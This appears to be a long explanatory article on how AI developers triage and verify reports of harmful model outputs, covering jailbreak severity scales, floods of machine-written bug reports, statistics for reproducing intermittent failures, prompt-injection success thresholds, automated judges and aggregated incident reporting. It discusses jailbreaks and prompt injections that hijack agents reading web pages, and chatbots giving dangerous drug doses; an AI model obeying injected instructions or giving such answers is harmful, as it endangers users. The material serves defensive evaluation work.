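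In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a similar scale for all developers. It scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on each of four components, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. For example, a jailbreak scores 3 for scope if it works without redesign on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, and 3 for ease of deployment if a novice can use it to automate an attack. A jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, but ordinary policies and security ratings can deal with it. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

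Both scales measure the jailbreak itself more than where it is used. Resilient Cyber argues that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. The newsletter also questions whether people will trust a scale maintained by the companies whose models are being assessed, and favours an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit developing its own AI scoring system. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so he isn't neutral either, but the concern is sound. In June, the company that judged the jailbreak minor was also losing customers while its models were offline.

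### Machine-written reports

A good severity scale is little help if staff can't get to the serious reports. The best evidence on this problem comes from software security, where AI now lets people write convincing bug reports with almost no effort.

curl, an open-source tool for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January 2026. ITPro's *‘This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions’* reports that the project had received seven AI-generated submissions within 16 hours. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that the reports placed a "high load" on the people who handled them, and that he hoped to "reduce the noise". Seven reports would hardly trouble Google, but they can occupy a small open-source team for days.

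Google paused only part of its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026, though some headlines suggested a broader pause. According to Help Net Security, Google is still handling earlier reports, may accept some new ones about product flaws through its cloud programme, and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

Casey Ellis, who founded Bugcrowd, argues in *Needle problem?* (2026) that plausible reports create more work than obvious nonsense, because a skilled person may need an hour to establish that there is nothing there. He cites figures from a talk about Microsoft's queue, which now receives about 10,000 reports a month, ten times as many as before. The share with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has fallen to 24%. If each of those reports takes an hour, they still take up 2,400 hours a month, or full-time work for about 15 people.

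A company can check a report about a chatbot by automatically rerunning the prompt to see what its model does, whereas a claimed software bug may need a specially built test. However, even if a company receives a flood of chatbot reports, most of them might be true. FAR.AI's software found 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 by random search alone. Checking whether each of them works would not shorten the queue of reports, but good rules on duplicates would.

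### Caps, deposits and reputation

A *cap* limits how many reports each person can send. It is quick and easy to introduce, but it restricts good researchers as much as spammers, and spammers can open more accounts. Apple's cap kept a start-up from reporting a serious flaw in macOS. Ellis accepts limits only as a temporary measure, since a flaw remains dangerous even if the company has no time to read the report. Negotiated limits seem better for known senders. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic agrees on a manageable rate with an open-source project's maintainers before sending them a large batch of bug reports. A company could do the same with its most productive testers and exempt any reports they believe are urgent.

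With a *deposit*, the reporter pays a small sum and gets it back unless the report is invalid. Sending a report is profitable on average when *pR* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, where *p* is the chance that the report is valid, *R* is the reward and *D* is the deposit. A spammer whose reports each have a 1% chance of earning $250 would lose money with any deposit above about $2.53, while a deposit of that size would hardly affect a careful tester with a 60% chance. If the reward were $25,000, deterring the same spammer would take a deposit above about $253, which many honest testers can't risk.

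Deposits also give the company a reason to reject reports, so an independent party should hold the money. Ordinary users, such as a nurse who wants to warn a company about a dangerous dose, shouldn't have to pay a deposit.

Reputation systems favour people whose earlier reports were valid. This works reasonably well among professional bug hunters, but a member of the public, such as a pharmacist, has probably never reported anything before and may never do so again. A company could use reputation to decide which reports to read first, but it should be wary of using it to decide which to read at all. It could also reserve some staff time for reports from newcomers.

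### What an automated filter saves and loses

A filter can process far more reports than people can, but its value depends on how rare valid reports are. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive, of which 30 are valid, and a filter passes 95% of the valid ones and 10% of the others. On average, staff then have 28.5 valid and 97 invalid reports to read, about 126 in total. The table compares this with having no filter, and with a case where machine-written reports are more convincing and 40% of them pass the filter.

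| | Reports to read | Share that are valid | Valid reports lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 3% | 0 |
| Passes 10% of invalid reports | About 126 | 23% | 1 or 2 |
| Passes 40% of invalid reports | About 417 | 7% | 1 or 2 |

More than three quarters of the reports that pass the better filter are still invalid, so the filter can't replace human judgement. But if each report takes an hour to review, the filter saves about 874 hours, or roughly 580 hours for each valid report it loses. That is worthwhile if the lost report describes a rude poem, but not if it describes a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. Ellis's company designed its queues on the principle that a real flaw must never be dismissed, because the next person to find it might not report it. He still defends the principle, but admits that the queues can't handle so many plausible reports.

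Real filters may well be less accurate than the one in this example. Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *JADES* that existing automatic methods for judging whether a jailbreak succeeded often misread the model's answer and disagree with people. *SceneJailEval* reports an F1 score of 0.917 for its own judge on a dataset its developers built. F1 combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of real cases it catches. If the two shares are equal, about one in 12 of the judge's positive verdicts is wrong, and it misses about one in 12 real cases. It might do worse on reports written by people trying to fool it.

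Using a filter to order the queue is safer than using it to delete reports. Staff would read the 126 promising reports first and keep the other 874, returning to one if a similar report arrived later.

The company also needs to check whether the filter passes 95% of valid reports. Reading a random 50 of the 874 would reveal very little, since there would be only about an 8% chance of finding a valid one. A better test would be to slip 100 old reports, already known to be valid, into the queue and count how many pass. These should include reports from patients, people writing in a second language and others who don't write like security researchers. If patients sent about 8% of the valid reports, the filter could pass 95% overall while passing 98% of those from professionals and only 60% of those from patients.

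## Reproducing failures that occur only some of the time

The pharmacist who reported the wrong methotrexate dose saw it in 3 of 20 conversations. If the true failure rate is 15%, an engineer at the company who asks the chatbot the same question ten times has about a 20% chance of getting the correct weekly dose every time (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.197). Ten correct answers would therefore be weak evidence that the pharmacist made a mistake or that someone has already fixed the problem.

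### Why a true report may not repeat

The simplest explanation for an intermittent failure is chance. A model's answers can vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but a dangerous word could appear just as rarely.

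The differences came from server load. When the researchers made the server add numbers in the same order whatever the load, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slowed a test job on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, an open program for running models. With this approach, whoever runs the server can replay an answer exactly, which helps engineers study a failure they have already found. But replay may not recover the answer a user received, because the public server was probably running in its ordinary mode.

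A model's input also usually includes more than the user's question. The company adds hidden instructions, the product may add saved notes about the user, and a search tool may add web pages. For example, a saved note that a patient takes folic acid every day might make a chatbot more likely to recommend methotrexate every day. The pharmacist switched memory off, so she would not see that failure.

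The product can also change between the report and the test, which caused confusion in two episodes at Anthropic. Both involved poor answers, not harmful ones, but an engineer investigating a harmful answer would face the same obstacles.

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs. One of them sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. It initially affected 0.8% of requests, so ten independent tries would have missed it about 92% of the time. A routine change then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to stay on it. As a result, some users accurately reported one bad answer after another while others accurately reported no problem.

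Another of the bugs appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug on one model but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. The company undid the change there anyway, which was sensible because doing so had little downside.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode with the company's coding tool in March and April 2026. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning and later added a hidden instruction to keep answers short. It had also introduced a bug that, once a session had been idle for more than an hour, discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every subsequent turn. A tester who opened a new conversation for each trial would never have triggered this bug. Two unrelated internal experiments also hid it from Anthropic's staff,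 who needed more than a week to confirm the cause. The company now wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as the public.

### What the developer can restore

The developer can often reconstruct conditions that the reporter never saw, but only if its systems kept the right records.

| Cause of variation | What the reporter can do | What the developer may be able to restore |
|---|---|---|
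| Random draws | Ask again | The original answer; the exact draws only if the system saved them |
| Server load | Nothing | Usually nothing |
| Hidden instructions | Usually nothing | The version in use at the time |
| Memory | Copy the saved notes, if the product shows them | The notes as they stood that day, if the system keeps old copies |
| Tools | Save the web pages or search results | The text that the tool returned, if the log includes it |
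| Model update | Record the date and time | The version that was running, if the company still has it |

Privacy rules can prevent engineers from using these records. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. A user who presses the report button may therefore give staff evidence they couldn't otherwise see.

Staff can check a log to confirm whether the model gave an answer, but they need new trials to estimate how often it fails. Replaying the same random draws doesn't help them estimate that rate, because it only repeats a single event.

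### How many trials are enough

If a failure has rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* trials miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, this must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

| Failure rate | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Finding out what a model usually does takes fewer trials than reproducing an occasional failure. Larsen found that for one small model at temperature 1.0, a single answer matched the majority verdict 90.3% of the time, and three answers matched it about 95% of the time. But if a chatbot usually recommends the right dose and recommends a fatal one in 15% of conversations, a majority verdict would miss the failure.

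When *n* trials produce no failures, the same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*, which is called the *rule of three*. After 300 safe answers, staff can say that the rate is probably below 1%. The rule overstates the limit for very small tests. For five safe answers it gives 60%, but the exact limit is 45%.

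When there are *k* failures in *n* trials, the observed rate needs a confidence interval. The Wilson interval works reasonably well for small samples:

(*k* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²) ± *z* / (*n* + *z*²) × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The pharmacist's 3 failures in 20 give an interval of 5% to 36%. If she had seen 30 failures in 200, the observed rate would still be 15%, but the interval would narrow to 11% to 21%.

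Now suppose the engineer runs 40 trials and sees no failures. If the failure rate were the same in both tests, the chance that all three failures would fall among the pharmacist's 20 conversations, out of 60, would be about 3%. The engineer should therefore check whether he is testing the same version with the same settings she used before he doubts her report.

These formulas all assume that trials are independent. Sticky routing breaks this assumption, since 20 trials from one account may reveal little more than the state of one server. Spreading trials over several accounts and times of day reduces the problem.

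### Failures found by searching

Many reporters try a large number of prompts and send in the one that failed. Suppose a tester tries 200 prompts once each, and each has a 1% failure rate. She can expect two failures. If she reports one of those prompts and staff run it ten more times, they have about a 90% chance of not seeing the failure (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904).

Her report is still true, because the model did produce the harmful answer. She found that about 1% of her attempts on this subject produced harmful answers, and staff should test that claim. They should not treat the reported prompt as special, because it was no worse than the other 199. Running all 200 prompts ten times each would produce about 20 harmful answers, whereas ten runs of the reported prompt would probably produce none.

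Staff need to know how many prompts the reporter tried, including those that caused no failure. The judges at the 2024 DEF CON contest could check this because the organisers had recorded every prompt, but a company that receives a report by e-mail has to ask. Staff should also leave the original failure out when they calculate the failure rate. The reporter chose the prompt because it failed, so including that failure would exaggerate the rate.

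### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI's rule that an attack must work at least half the time applies only to prompt injections. The announcement of its safety bounty doesn't specify how many trials a reporter must run.

That omission matters a great deal. Suppose one reviewer accepts a report if at least 5 of 10 attempts succeed, and another requires at least 50 of 100:

| True success rate | Chance of passing with 10 attempts | Chance of passing with 100 attempts |
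|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | Below 0.1% |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |

With ten attempts, an attack that is too unreliable passes more than a third of the time, and one that exactly meets the standard fails 38% of the time. A tester whose attack narrowly fails could try again and send in the better result. OpenAI could prevent this by publishing the number of attempts and running the deciding test itself.

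The programme's own page seems more flexible than the announcement. As quoted in *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, it accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", provided the researcher shows the result isn't a fluke. The two statements are compatible if 50% is the normal standard and severe cases can be exceptions. But a reporter with a dangerous attack that works 20% of the time can't tell what evidence would be enough.

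The main argument for a high threshold is that it saves time. If each attempt with an agent takes five minutes to run and check, five attempts take 25 minutes, but the 299 needed to look for a failure that occurs 1% of the time take about 25 hours. A high threshold also keeps out flukes. An attack that works 1% of the time would pass a test that requires 5 successes in 10 attempts about once in 40 million tests, so even someone who tried thousands of such prompts would be unlikely to get one through by luck.

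The main argument against dismissing rare failures is that they can still harm many people. If 10,000 agents read a web page containing an attack that works 10% of the time, the attacker hijacks about 1,000 of them without having to retry. A harmful answer that appears in 1 in 100,000 conversations would appear about 100 times in 10 million.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a few trials can miss. The researchers gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

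The Effective Altruism Forum essay calls the 50% threshold far too high and suggests that a single success might be enough, because terrorists seeking a weapon would need only one successful jailbreak. This is a good argument about jailbreaks, but OpenAI's rule doesn't cover them. For prompt injection, requiring only one success would mean accepting many flukes.

A lower threshold with a fixed number of attempts would be better than either extreme. For example, OpenAI could require three successes in 60 new attempts for attacks that do serious damage. An attack with a true success rate of 10% would pass about 95% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% would pass about 2% of the time. At five minutes per attempt, the test would take five hours, which is reasonable for an attack that could empty someone's e-mail account but excessive for one that changes the colour of a calendar entry.

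### Testing other wordings

Two people rarely ask a question in the same words, so the failure rate for the reported wording may be a poor measure of the public's risk. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Staff should therefore test the exact wording to check whether the report is accurate, and a set of paraphrases to find out how far the problem extends. For the methotrexate report, staff could write 20 versions of the question, including some with spelling mistakes and some written as if by a worried relative. Every version must have the same correct answer, so none should mention cancer, for which doctors prescribe the drug differently.

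Staff should count failures separately for each version. Suppose they run each of the 20 versions ten times and see ten failures in 200 trials. The average rate is 5%, but the failures could be spread over many versions or all come from one that fails every time. In the second case, a patient who uses that wording will always get the wrong dose. The Wilson interval for 10 in 200 would also be misleading, because the 200 trials aren't independent draws from a single rate.

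### Stopping early

Running 299 trials is wasteful if the first ten answers all contain the error. However, stopping as soon as the results look convincing can produce false conclusions. Suppose an attack works 40% of the time, and a tester continues until at least half of her attempts have succeeded. She has a 64% chance of reaching that point within two attempts and an 80% chance of reaching it eventually. An ordinary confidence interval can also stop being valid when testers keep updating it and use it to decide when to stop. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, addresses this problem.

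Testers can avoid the problem by keeping a running score. Suppose a reporter claims that a failure occurs at least 10% of the time, and staff suspect that the rate is closer to 1%. The score starts at 1. Each safe answer multiplies it by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, because a safe answer is 1.1 times as likely at a rate of 1% as at 10%. Each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.10 = 0.1. Staff can reject the claim if the score reaches 20, because the chance of that ever happening if the reporter is right is at most 1 in 20, however often they check. Reaching 20 takes 32 safe answers in a row, only three more than the 29 trials in a fixed test. If there is one failure, it takes 56 safe answers.

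Staff can keep a mirror-image score to test whether the rate is at most 1%. A failure multiplies this score by 10, and a safe answer divides it by 1.1. Two failures within the first 18 answers take the score past 20, so staff can stop and conclude that the rate is above 1%.

Statisticians call such scores *e-processes*. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same theory to search for failures while limiting false alarms, no matter how testers choose their prompts or when they stop.

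*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an interval for a single prompt's failure rate that is meant to hold after every trial. The margin on each side of the observed rate is √(ln(2 log₂(2*n*)/*δ*) / (2*n*)), where *n* is the number of trials and *δ* is the accepted risk of error. With *δ* at 0.05, staff would need 296 safe answers in a row to bring the upper limit down to 10%. They don't have to choose two rates in advance, but studying rare failures this way takes many trials.

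### Errors by an automated judge

Most companies can't afford to pay people to read thousands of test answers, so they often use another AI model as a judge. The judge's mistakes then affect the measured rate. Larsen had two models judge the same answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The label changed at least once for 32% of the requests with one judge and for 27.3% with the other.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct for such mistakes. Their formula, from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, needs two facts about the judge. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless answers that it passes. The corrected rate is

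(flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 answers, or 5%. To check the judge, staff test it on answers from similar conversations that people have labelled, 100 as harmful and 200 as harmless. It flags 90 of the harmful answers and 4 of the harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.98. The corrected failure rate is (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or about 3.4%. Roughly 19 of the 50 flagged answers are probably false alarms.

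The correction also makes the result much less certain. If staff trusted the judge completely, the 95% interval would be 3.8% to 6.5%. The method of Lee and colleagues, which allows for the small number of answers that people labelled, gives 0.2% to 5.9%.

False alarms matter most when failures are rare, because nearly all the answers are harmless and even a good judge will wrongly flag some of them. If the same judge flagged 2% of the answers, the corrected rate would be zero. For rare failures, it usually takes less work for people to read every flagged answer. Reading 50 answers about methotrexate takes an hour or two and removes the false alarms. Staff should also read some of the answers the judge passed, to see what it missed.

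The experiment by Angell and colleagues also depends on an automated judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, a perfectly safe model would still appear to give at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples for about 63% of the requests. The judge must have made such mistakes less often on Olmo's answers, since it flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of the requests. But a judge can make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, so the exact figure of 74% for Llama deserves some caution.

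*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating whether a rate is corrected, how people checked the judge and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers. It also warns against assuming that a judge is equally accurate for two models. This matters when a company tests a report on an old and a new version of a model, since the judge's mistakes could make the two versions' failure rates appear to differ when they don't.

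### Forecasting rare failures

Some failures are too rare to find by repeating the prompt. If a failure occurs in 1 in a million trials, staff would need about three million trials for a 95% chance of seeing it. The developer can use other methods because it has access to the model.

Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal calculations to create an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often, then sample from that version. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's, so an answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write counts as a thousandth of a failure. This let them estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Users of a commercial chatbot can't do this, because they can't alter the model or see these probabilities.

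Testers may have tried 1,000 prompts without finding a bad one, while the public will send millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap. The researchers measure the probability that each test prompt leads to the harmful answer, even if it is tiny. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten highest. The highest scores tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the researchers fit a line to those ten points and extend it to the much larger number the public will send.

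Suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴) and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 1,000 (10⁻³). The tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by 0.75. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will fail at a rate of 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 1 in 180, and the worst of 100,000 at about 1 in 50. A prompt that fails 1 in 50 times is a serious problem, even though no prompt in the original test had a failure rate above 1 in 1,000.

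The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over a wider range of test sizes. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the prompts did so in 72%. The forecasts are useful for deciding whether a danger deserves more testing, but an error of a factor of ten could mean predicting 10 poisonings when there would be 100.

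Jones and colleagues never forecast more than a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and they used models from 2024. They also assumed that the public would send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, but attackers change their methods when the old ones fail. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific answer, which a developer can calculate without sampling. For example, a developer could calculate the probability of "Take 10 mg once a day", but this would miss every other wording of the same advice.

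### A protocol with three verdicts

The following protocol would suit most reports of harmful answers:

1. Find the original conversation in the logs, if the reporter agrees and the records still exist. Note whether it contains the reported answer.
2. Restore the model version, hidden instructions, settings, memory and tool results as far as possible. List anything that is missing.
3. Before testing, write down what counts as a failure, the lowest rate that would matter, the number of trials and the rule for stopping early.
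4. Run the exact prompt on the public version of the product, from several accounts and at different times. Use new conversations unless the failure seems to need a long one.
5. Run paraphrases and count their results separately.
6. Have a person check every answer that the automated judge flags and a sample of those it passes.
7. Give one of three verdicts, and send it to the reporter with the counts and conditions.

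| Verdict | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed, with a rate | The failure appeared in new trials | "The daily dose appeared in 6 of 60 conversations (10%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 20%) on the version of 14 September" |
| Not confirmed, with an upper bound | No failures appeared under conditions close to the original | "The daily dose appeared in none of 300 conversations, so the rate is probably below 1%" |
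| Untestable | Staff can't restore conditions that probably mattered | "We no longer have the model version or the conversation" |

The severity of the harm should determine the lowest failure rate that matters, and therefore the number of trials. For a rude joke, 29 trials are plenty. For a question about methotrexate, even 300 safe answers may not be enough, because they don't rule out a failure rate just below 1%. If 2,000 people ask the question every month, that rate would give almost 20 of them a wrong answer.

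A reporter can be right even when the verdict is "not confirmed". If the log contains the reported answer, staff should say so in the verdict, since the failure did happen and only its rate is in doubt. A company can also act without confirming the failure, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4. Adding a warning to answers about methotrexate takes little work and would protect patients even if the failure is very rare.

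Staff will be tempted to label some reports "not confirmed" when "untestable" is more accurate. The bromide case would be untestable without the conversation or the original model. Asking a newer chatbot about salt 300 times could give a good upper bound on that chatbot's failure rate, but it would provide no evidence about the answer the man received. A company should keep untestable reports on file, because another user may later report the same failure with a full transcript.

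## Finding patterns across many reports

A report that staff can't reproduce may still be useful alongside others like it. Suppose 40 people write to a company over two months to say that its chatbot told a relative to stop taking lithium, and none of them has a transcript. Any one of them could be mistaken, and staff would probably have to label each report "untestable". But 40 strangers are unlikely to make the same mistake about the same drug, so the company has a good reason to investigate.

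Combining reports matters most for harms that are hard to see in a single conversation. A false statement may appear only once in a thousand answers. A loan applicant rejected by a biased model sees only her own result. Someone who develops a delusion over several months may never receive an answer that looks dangerous by itself.

### Aggregated individual reporting

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for combining such reports. People affected by a particular AI system report their bad experiences with it. The organiser analyses the reports together as they arrive and decides what results would lead it to act. The content of a report depends on the harm. An applicant who suspects bias in a bank's loan algorithm might give her demographic details and a claim of discrimination, while a ChatGPT user might send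 a transcript with notes.

The researchers model their proposal mainly on the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US government database. Because one report proves little, officials look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Bug bounties, by contrast, usually handle reports one at a time, and AI incident databases cover so many systems that they are mostly useful for counting news events. The researchers knew of no public system like the one they propose in mainstream use for AI.

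A developer that runs such a system knows when it released each update and can fix what it finds, but it can also keep the findings to itself. A regulator or charity has no reason to hide them, but it usually lacks the developer's data and can't change the model.

### Raising an alarm

The organiser needs a rule for deciding when a pattern is more than chance. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents one for finding groups that suffer more harm than others. The organiser lists the groups, finds each group's share of all users and chooses a multiple, β. The test then looks for evidence that a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of users. For example, if women over 65 make up 10% of users and β is 2, the test looks for evidence that they send more than 20% of the reports. The groups can also be batches of a medicine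 or versions of a chatbot's model.

The researchers use a running score, like the one for repeated trials of a prompt, so that the organiser can check the result after every report. The score works like a series of bets. The organiser starts with an imaginary $1 for each group and bets that the next report will come from that group. In the example, a moderate stake multiplies the money by 1.4 if the report comes from a woman over 65 and by 0.9 if it doesn't. If exactly 20% of reports come from these women, the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.

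In a fair game, the chance that $1 ever grows to $290 is at most 1 in 290. If the organiser tests 29 groups and raises an alarm when the money for any group reaches $290, the chance of any false alarm is therefore at most 10%, however long the test runs. If half the reports come from women over 65, the money for that group typically reaches $290 after about 50 reports. The researchers' version also adjusts the stake as reports arrive.

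The researchers tried the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β at 2, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected. The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew in advance which side effect to look for.

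Also, an alarm shows only that a group sends more than its share of reports, which could mean that its members complain more readily. Dai and colleagues show how to allow for this. If a group's share of reports is 1.75 times its share of users, and its members report at most 25% more readily than average, their risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The organiser needs other evidence to justify the 25% limit.

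The second experiment used real mortgage decisions from 2019 but simulated which rejected applicants would complain. With β at 1.2, the betting test needed between 403 and 638 reports on average. Financially healthy applicants in the groups it flagged first were at least 65% more likely than average to be turned down. A faster, approximate test did much worse in one simulation, where β was 1.6 and people with weak finances complained most. The groups it flagged first had an average risk only 5% above normal, which shows that a quick alarm can result from poor reports.

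### The proportional reporting ratio

The betting test requires knowing each group's share of users, which outsiders rarely do. Similarly, drug regulators often don't know how many people have taken a medicine. One of their standard tools is the *proportional reporting ratio*, which needs only the reports. To calculate it, they take the share of one product's reports that concern a particular problem and divide it by the same share for other products.

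Suppose a reporting programme has received these reports about a chatbot:

| | Wrong drug doses | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 |
| Other versions | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Wrong doses account for 3% of reports about the new version (60 of 2,000) and 1% of reports about the others (100 of 10,000), a ratio of 3. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.2 to 4.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Under a common rule of thumb in drug safety, a ratio of at least 2 counts as a signal if there are at least three cases and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts are from those expected by chance, is at least 4. The statistic here is about 50, so this ratio counts as a signal.

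The 3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't mean that 3% of the new version's answers about doses are wrong. The ratio also doesn't show whether the new version fails more often than the others. If people had 1 million conversations with the new version and 20 million with the others, there would be 60 dose reports per million conversations for the new version and 5 for the others. If they had 10 million with the new version and 5 million with the others, the ratio would still be 3, but the rates would be 6 and 20 per million, and the new version would look safer.

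A topic's share of complaints can be very different from its share of use. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, studied posts on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30% of the complaints about it involved emotional support or attachment, but an OpenAI study had found that these topics made up only about 2% of messages to ChatGPT.

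Unrelated complaints can also hide a signal. Suppose 4,000 users of the new version complained that the company had withdrawn an older one. Wrong doses would then make up only 60 of 6,000 reports, or 1%, and the ratio would fall to 1, even though the doses were just as dangerous. Such a surge is realistic, as the forum received about 700 posts a day in the week after GPT-5's release, compared with its usual 125. Staff should therefore also calculate the ratio without complaints about prices, log-ins and withdrawn products.

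### What misleads, and how to check

| Problem | How it misleads | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No count of total use | A popular version collects more reports even if it is safer | Divide by the number of conversations with each version, or ask the developer for a range |
| Burst after news coverage | People report old cases, or start to notice a problem that was always there | Count separately the events that happened before the coverage, and see whether reports about other versions rose too |
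| Organised campaign | A few people create what looks like a widespread problem | Count each person once, look for copied wording and recalculate without the busiest accounts |
| Groups that rarely report | Harm to them never triggers an alarm | Read a random sample of their conversations, with consent, or contact some of them directly |
| Changing categories | A new option on the form looks like a new harm | Sort the old reports again under the new categories before comparing |

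Under-reporting distorts the ratio only when reporting rates differ. If 94% of problems go unreported for every type of problem and every version, both shares stay the same. But a group that suffers twice the average harm and is half as likely to report it will look normal.

One enthusiastic reporter can skew a set of reports just as a campaign can. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed doctors' comments on a program that writes up medical appointments at a large US hospital system. The doctors left 467 comments across 50,123 appointments. One doctor wrote 151 of the comments, and 415 of the 470 doctors wrote none. A cluster of 67 complaints about sleep medicine seems to come from a single specialist, so it shows that the program made mistakes in that field but not that it was worse there than elsewhere. The doctors who wrote nothing may have corrected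 errors without reporting them, so their silence doesn't show that the program worked well for them.

News coverage is harder to allow for because it can prompt accurate reports as well as doubtful ones. In August 2025 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that stories of people losing touch with reality after intense chatbot use had gone viral in recent weeks. Someone who read one might have recognised what had happened to her brother months earlier and reported it. It would be a mistake to discard her report because it arrived during the coverage, or to count it as evidence that the problem grew in August.

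The incompatible categories and missing model versions that Longpre and colleagues found also make it hard to combine different organisations' figures. Many existing collections don't have the data for a table like the one of dose reports above.

### Grouping reports by meaning

Many reports arrive as free text, and people describe the same failure in different words. A language model can turn each report into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Another program groups reports whose numbers are close. "It said to take my arthritis tablets daily" and "Mum was told methotrexate every morning" could end up in the same group although they share hardly any words. A language model can then suggest a name for each group, and staff should check that name by reading some of the group's reports.

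There is little good evidence on how accurate this grouping is. In the hospital study, the first attempt set aside 148 of the 467 comments as noise, although they clearly included safety problems. Dai and colleagues then removed 77 comments on other subjects and grouped the rest again, which separated the types of error more clearly. The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned medication errors such as wrong doses and misspelled drug names. The researchers found that a language model summarised the groups reasonably well, but a good summary doesn't prove that each comment is in the right group.

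A company could test its own system by asking two people to sort 200 randomly chosen reports without seeing how the model grouped them. The sample should contain reports that the system set aside as noise, because they may include a new kind of failure.

Grouping reports poorly can hide a trend. Dai and colleagues built a monitor called PuLSE, which groups Reddit posts by meaning and uses a sequential test to detect whether a subject is growing. The monitor raised an alarm about the growing use of ChatGPT for therapy when its categories were learned from posts up to April 2024, but not when they were learned from the first 16 weeks of posts.

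### Complaints about chatbots and delusions

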